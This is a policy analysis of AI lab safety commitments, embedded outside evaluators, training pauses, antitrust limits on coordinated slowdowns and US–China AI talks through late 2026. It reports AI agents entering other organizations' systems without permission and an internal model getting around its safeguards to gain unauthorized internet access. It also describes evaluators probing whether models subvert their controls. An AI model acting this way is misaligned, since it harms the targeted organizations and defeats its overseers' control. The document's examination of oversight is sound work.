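In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise required nothing of OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify. OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues instead that developers must keep competing while they work out common standards.

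Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March. Anthropic may have lost a lot by waiting, though nobody knows how Claude would have done if it had come out first. The decision achieved little as a signal to rivals, because Anthropic explained it publicly only after ChatGPT's release, when it was too late for them to reciprocate.

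At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds, whatever its rivals did. Most of the large American signatories published a framework by the deadline, though xAI published only a draft. The second promise was far harder for outsiders to check than the first, because each company chose its own thresholds and tested its own models against them.

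### Promises with exits

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Under the revision, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

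The clause protects OpenAI from being the only careful developer, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's standards. If several companies had such a clause, one reckless release could justify a second company in relaxing its standards, which could then justify a third in doing the same. The duty to announce an adjustment helps because it gives the rival a chance to dispute the facts. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

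Four months later OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a more concrete exchange. Each had used its own alignment tests to check the other's public models for unwanted behavior, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

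The exchange was reciprocal, since both companies gave comparable access and accepted the risk of embarrassment. It also survived a commercial quarrel. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The Incidents at Sea meetings lasted for similar reasons, as they too were technical and narrow. However, the exchange covered models already on sale, so neither company learned what the other was training or how fast it was moving.

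Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With labs only months apart, this condition could free Anthropic from having to pause most of the time. Patell and Guest doubted that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, and customers and investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic much. Nine months after the change, it went public in a record-breaking debut, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

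### Restraint after accidents

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 could not commit their companies to anything. But their letter showed each company something it may not have known, that people inside its rivals, some of them senior, wanted a way to slow down together. In an assurance game, that kind of belief makes restraint worth trying. The signers also took a small personal risk, since their employers might have disliked the letter, and this made it slightly more credible than a statement that risked nothing.

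OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks, Axios reported. It also held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Business Standard.

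OpenAI now cites the September pause as evidence of its restraint, describing it as safety and security work done "at a real competitive cost," but does not mention the incident. The pause may well have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But any company that has just lost control of a model has to worry about customers, regulators and courts, even if it intends to exploit its rivals. The pause should therefore hardly change rivals' opinion of OpenAI.

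The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt training for weeks without dropping out of the competition. This weakens the claim that no developer can risk stopping, at least for short interruptions.

### The pledge on evaluators

On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The essay took its name from the employees' letter. Its plan resembles the design suggested by the laboratory experiments, combining a modest unconditional step with larger ones that depend on others taking part.

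The evaluators were also meant to make the later steps possible. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do likewise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the follow-up essay of November 30, explains why such matching occurs. Anthropic asks new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. If this is right, the pressure to reciprocate comes from competition for staff rather than gratitude toward a rival. The newsletter writer thezvi likes the mechanism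 but objects that recruits may name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, and that a company that stays in front to pull others toward safety also pulls them toward superintelligence.

The White House got a broader but weaker commitment on September 29. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing. The one-page document asks each company for four things:

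- controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

No court can enforce the accord, though President Trump called it "morally binding." It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply without knowing whether their safeguards were comparable. None of its four layers requires anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord does include Meta and xAI, and it commits the signatories to meet regularly to develop standards.

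### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic had evaluators in place within about five weeks. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. During negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

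OpenAI took nine weeks to publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyze what happens inside models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi remarks that this sounds more like contract work than inspection, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press accounts.

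| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and term | Six people, with access promised as ongoing | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves the staff Apollo can interview and may withhold some information | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
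| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Both companies installed evaluators, but OpenAI did not deliver what Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's task is narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) According to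 thezvi, the most important omission is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was supposed to be the evaluators' main job.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. Balesni also recalled asking colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and getting no good answer. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

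OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord, which asks only for some kind of outside evaluator. The program probably meets that standard. The accord may therefore have done some harm as well as good, by giving OpenAI a weaker promise to keep in place of Altman's stronger one. The timing also makes it hard to see the program as a voluntary signal. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

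Anthropic's greater openness has limits too. For METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what caused the speedup would have shown competitors how to speed up too, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

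That defense is reasonable, but it exposes a problem with verifying a slowdown this way. The evidence a rival would most like to see is often the evidence that would help it speed up its own work. An evaluator can examine that evidence on the rival's behalf, but the rival then has to trust an evaluator that the other company chose. METR is better placed than most evaluators because it works at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it had equal access to both, it could tell each whether the other was keeping a shared promise without revealing how either trains its models. It does not yet have equal access, and the companies have not asked it to do this.

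### The statements of November 30

Amodei's second essay proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier development more generally. It also announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. The company had postponed pre-training its next model, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building one, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. According to Reuters, Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of one model and paused general releases of new frontier models.

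Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the postponement, which makes it the best candidate so far for restraint offered as a signal. Anthropic attached no condition to it and would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company also used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. A suspicious rival could argue that a company with so many issues to fix had its own reason to stop.

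How much progress Anthropic gives up is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks without any progress would then set Anthropic back by about 12 weeks of progress at the old rate, with a range of 8 to 18. The true loss is smaller because the company can keep improving its existing models while pre-training is delayed. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in late November, so the delay is compatible with the February policy of pausing only with a lead.

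Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, and it gives up less research. Suppose a new frontier model arrives every 90 days and doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the company gets the equivalent of 180 days' work at the old speed in each cycle. With a 14-day wait, it gets 14 days at the old speed and 76 at double speed, equivalent to 166 days, a loss of 8 percent. A 60-day wait would lose a third of the work, and a 90-day wait would lose half. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. But nobody outside the company can observe the wait, and Anthropic decides which models are advanced enough to trigger it.

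OpenAI's statement, by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve. It also proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI did not announce a delay or waiting period of its own.

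It did make one concession, which was to publish how the perplexity of its models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually occur, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words. A lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and admits that the figures are competitively sensitive. For perplexity to work as a common measure, though, every company would have to use the same text, divide it into pieces in the same way and keep it out of training data. Outsiders would also have to confirm that OpenAI had included its best internal model.

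The race models suggest that publishing the figures makes a race safer if rivals respond by holding back together, but not if they respond by cutting corners. OpenAI clearly hopes they will hold back. In its statement, it complains of making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." This accurately describes the assurance problem, and is a sign that two months of pledges and evaluators had not solved it.

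### Matched words and matched restraint

| Step | What prompted it | Could rivals check it? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation, 2025 | A joint decision | Yes, by testing the models | Comparable access in both directions |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Security incidents | Not directly | Anthropic also paused in August, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic's evaluators, September 2026 | A unilateral offer | Partly, through published reports | OpenAI matched the words the same day and some of the access nine weeks later |
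| Anthropic's pre-training delay, November 2026 | A unilateral decision, according to Amodei | Perhaps, through METR | OpenAI published data but announced no delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | A unilateral decision | Not from outside | No known match |

No rival is known to have matched the delay, and the steps that rivals did match concerned information rather than speed. Their silence after November 30 doesn't yet show much, because companies need time to rearrange training schedules, and Anthropic itself began its delay before announcing it. Gorbachev's troop cuts took about a year to change American views. In early 2027, an observer could look for a rival that postpones a training run it was ready to start, without an accident that would explain the decision.

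METR found that Anthropic was accelerating during the same months in which Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for a slower pace. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis. A rival could reasonably believe Amodei meant what he wrote and still decline to slow down until it saw Anthropic do so.

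### Capture and marketing

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using its safety campaign to pursue regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He meant that Anthropic was alarming the public to obtain rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting small companies, and that the California safety law it had backed imposed its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

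Amodei's proposals of November 2026 fit Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture poorly in some respects. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. According to thezvi, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. However, Anthropic already has evaluators and writes risk reports, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a rival that has neither. The proposals could be both sincere and profitable, and Sacks's accusation does not bear on whether they would reduce the danger.

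A related suspicion is that warnings about powerful AI are meant to promote developers' shares. Shortly before Anthropic went public, METR published its finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast, a prospect that may excite investors more than it frightens them. The shares later fell below their $83 offering price, but they were up about 10 percent at $101.10 on November 30, the day Anthropic announced the delay, according to Reuters. One day's trading cannot show what investors thought of the delay, but if restraint reliably raised a company's share price, it would no longer be a costly signal.

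Restraint might still be welcome when a developer gives up little by it. Rivals can more easily copy a delay that investors reward, and in an assurance game, whether they copy it matters more than whether they admire it. The delay announced on November 30 also came after Anthropic had raised the money from its offering.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a joint promise to postpone new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

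Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Even an offer that nobody accepts can break the law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its management used a public earnings call to propose a truce in a price war. GRIT's explicit invitation to reciprocate is uncomfortably close to that proposal, and so is "we will delay our model if you delay yours." A court might well treat a safety delay differently from a scheme to raise prices, but companies will be reluctant to take that risk.

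Antitrust law still lets a company slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and lets a rival independently decide to do the same. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular arrangement, or ask Congress for an exemption. Agreements on evaluators and common tests are easier to defend than agreements on a common timetable because they do not limit what anyone sells. The law may be one reason companies have matched each other's statements about oversight more readily than each other's delays.

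### Rivals outside the group

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep every promise and still have to worry about other developers. Meta and xAI signed the accord, but neither is known to have given evaluators access like METR's at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could meet a legal duty to publish risk reports without taking it seriously, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too.

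No Chinese developer signed the accord, and American companies have had trouble making Chinese developers a coherent offer. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety without loosening export controls. He also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, which is partly why he rejects a full pause. A Chinese lab reading his two essays would learn that Anthropic favors moving more slowly but also wants to keep China behind, so the lab would have little reason to reciprocate.

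## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

China would take an offer of restraint seriously only if it came from the US government, because no American company can promise that its competitors or its government will also show restraint. The two countries' leaders have discussed AI at five meetings since November 2023, and have mostly agreed to hold further talks.

### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

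The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and that the two sides authorized further talks for 2024.

Those talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

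Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. Chinese leaders were more interested in applying AI across their economy than in building artificial general intelligence, so the extreme risks seemed abstract to them. They also tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Chinese officials were as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as they claimed.

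The disagreement matters for later talks. If Chinese officials did not believe in the danger, a frightening incident could change their minds. If they believed in it but suspected American motives, they would also need evidence that the limits would bind American companies. Such suspicion would be understandable, because an equal limit on further progress preserves the lead of whichever country is ahead.

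In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This still allowed AI to sort radar data or recommend a strike, so it was narrower than the agreement the Los Angeles Times describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Neither government offered the other any way to check compliance. Both probably found the promise easy to make because neither much wanted to give AI that decision, just as the United States and the Soviet Union did not much want the atmospheric tests they gave up in 1963.

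Sullivan valued the statement mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026.

### From Mythos to the September summit

Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments in spring 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the two countries should set up a channel for AI. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, the White House announced agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Trump and Xi also agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the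 first in two years.

In July China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (新京报, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026). But relations over AI were getting worse. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after American officials accused some of them of distilling American models. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao warned that this cycle could undermine the dialogue, and also criticized Beijing for not publishing its own agenda.

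Shortly before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions, which many observers took to be the Chinese government's. According to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the conditions were that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first show that any rules are equally effective against its own companies.

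The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that favors talks, argues that the second condition was already largely met. The US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, but had taken no comparable action against Chinese models that anyone can download. American state attorneys general were also investigating OpenAI.

On September 8, Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. He was predicting what China would do rather than objecting to a pause itself, and neither government is known to have tested that prediction by making the other a formal offer.

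Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the AI talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and treated them as part of wider trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

The summit that followed produced two results on AI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits," with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)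 points out that they did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

The White House said that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected the American wording (赵, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). Respecting the wording falls short of adopting it, and Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November. The word itself hardly matters, but the difference between the two accounts is a good reason to compare later American announcements with Chinese ones.

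### Shenzhen

Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. In its sentence on AI, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Some news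 reports treated this as a joint pledge. Xi had used nearly the same words about human control in a July speech, so they were not a concession made in Shenzhen. Washington had still not published its own account the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

American officials described more agreement in interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits on AI would be good. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

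Bessent went further on November 20. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement's scope in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," and no major operation should begin without human involvement. These are different promises, since the last would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it.

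VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction and could have included it. Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that neither side wanted to write down, or he may have given a specific military meaning to Xi's general phrase about human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

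Even a clear rule might have little effect if humans merely approved what a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. Liao said that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI.

At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch. This is consistent with what he told NBC, because he could accept limits that he and Xi chose while refusing rules from an international body. In September he had also been reluctant to add guardrails, on the grounds that they might weaken American leadership.

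Officials had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. If it did not, the White House could still claim that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen met its November deadline.

It is also unclear whether the incident channel has opened and which agencies staff it. Officials were preparing the November round within the trade consultations. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in October when the new dialogue would first meet, a spokesperson referred the question to "the competent authority," according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly. But trade negotiators are not an obvious choice to receive a technical warning at night, and an AI dialogue that depends on them could suffer whenever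 trade talks break down.

### What each side could check

| Agreement | Kind | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023: hold talks on AI | Talk | Whether a delegation came, as it did in Geneva |
| Peru, 2024: humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Reciprocal statement | Nothing, without access to command systems |
| Beijing, May 2026: start an official dialogue | Talk | Whether a delegation came, as it did in September |
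| Washington, September 2026: continue the dialogue | Talk, with a deadline | Whether officials met by the end of November |
| Washington, September 2026: set up an incident channel | Commitment that can partly be checked | Whether the line opens and someone answers, but not which incidents the other side conceals |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: draw up an action plan | Talk | Whether the plan appears |
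| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans involved in military decisions | Statement reported by one side | Nothing |

No agreement limits how capable an AI system either country may build. CCTV's post came closer to addressing such limits than any of the summits did. The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and recommends a working group to find out what Beijing meant by it.

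### The chip rule of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. US rules already barred China from getting the most advanced chips, so Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia to train their models. The new rule was meant to stop this, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Beijing called the rule "economic coercion," and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

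Conciliatory and hostile steps alternated throughout the month. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports the military contacts and the remarks by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official.

| Date in 2026 | Conciliatory | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| November 2–3 | Defense officials discuss crisis communication in Washington | |
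| November 10 | Bessent describes plans to share testing methods | |
| November 16 and the days after | | Washington issues the chip rule; Beijing threatens countermeasures |
| November 18–20 | Officers meet in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| November 30–December 1 | Colby says Washington is not seeking to strangle China | Washington warns American firms about operating in China; Beijing accuses it of "malicious smearing" |

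By mid-November the United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department also helped draft the chip curbs. He sees no conflict between the two, because he considers keeping humans in charge of military operations unrelated to commercial competition. But he also argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, holding back Chinese AI is a safety measure. But CCTV's first condition was that Washington should keep security threats and competition separate.

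Washington can fairly reply that the rule closed a gap in existing controls rather than opening a new area of conflict. Colby says the United States insists on a favorable balance of power but does not want to destroy its rival. A China seeking security would find this only partly reassuring, because the balance Washington considers favorable is one in which China is weaker.

Beijing may not have taken the rule as evidence of what Trump himself wants. According to a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times, Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions within the administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. That would explain why Xi greeted Trump at the airport two days after the rule came out, something he had never done for a foreign leader. Chinese restraint may therefore depend heavily on Trump, who has two years left in office.

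### Can a channel build trust while the contest sharpens?

In Geneva, American officials wanted to talk about dangerous AI, while Chinese officials wanted to talk about chips. The chip controls have since become tighter. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US government issued its chip rule 11 days before the talks planned for November 27.

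Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. VOA reports him as saying that the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, the United States will not want to share its advantage, and China will not want to accept limits that preserve it. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

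The Los Angeles Times raises a different worry, that in AI talks China could again say it is behind and ask for concessions in return for cooperating. Washington came to believe that earlier bargains with Beijing, over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and over cybersecurity, had put American companies at a disadvantage. This is a better argument against a broad agreement than against an incident channel, which requires neither side to give up chips or slow its research. But a warning can still reveal capabilities, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

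Supporters of a narrow channel argue that it can start without trust. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party should fear an American model that escapes control and causes chaos in China, and would therefore want early warning out of self-interest. Xiao proposes starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into something more formal. Sam Bresnick of CSET would settle for a conversation in which each government explains how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

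The military talks give this view some support. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, within days of the chip rule, whereas Beijing had canceled the same talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But one meeting, held while the two presidents were on friendly terms, is not much evidence. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents remained unfinished, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it.

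A channel's effect on trust depends on what people send over it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington would honor mutual restraint. It also thinks a restrained government would have issued the chip rule 50 percent of the time, and an exploitative one 90 percent of the time. The rule then lowers Beijing's estimate to 19 percent. Agreeing to set up a channel does not raise it, because an exploitative government would agree too. But suppose Washington then promptly warns Beijing about an embarrassing accident, which a restrained government would do 90 percent of the time and an exploitative one 50 percent. The warning would bring the estimate back to 30 percent.

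These numbers are invented, and a real government would not revise its beliefs so neatly. A few honest warnings seem more likely to convince Beijing that American warnings are reliable than that Washington has given up trying to stay ahead. Trust in the warnings alone would still help in a crisis. An unused channel could weaken that trust if one government learned from the press about an accident that the other had known about for days.

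## AI incidents of 2026 and the design of a warning channel

In 2026, agents built by American developers entered the systems of companies and at least one government without permission. Some victims learned of the intrusions weeks or months later, although they were on good terms with the developer. None of these intrusions is known to have crossed between the United States and China. But a warning between rival governments would also depend on a developer noticing the incident, deciding to tell someone, and reaching a person who can act.

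### From accident to warning

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Noticed the attack itself; learned the source on July 20 | July 16; the source on July 21 |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | OpenAI's email arrived September 10; staff read it September 11 | September 24 |
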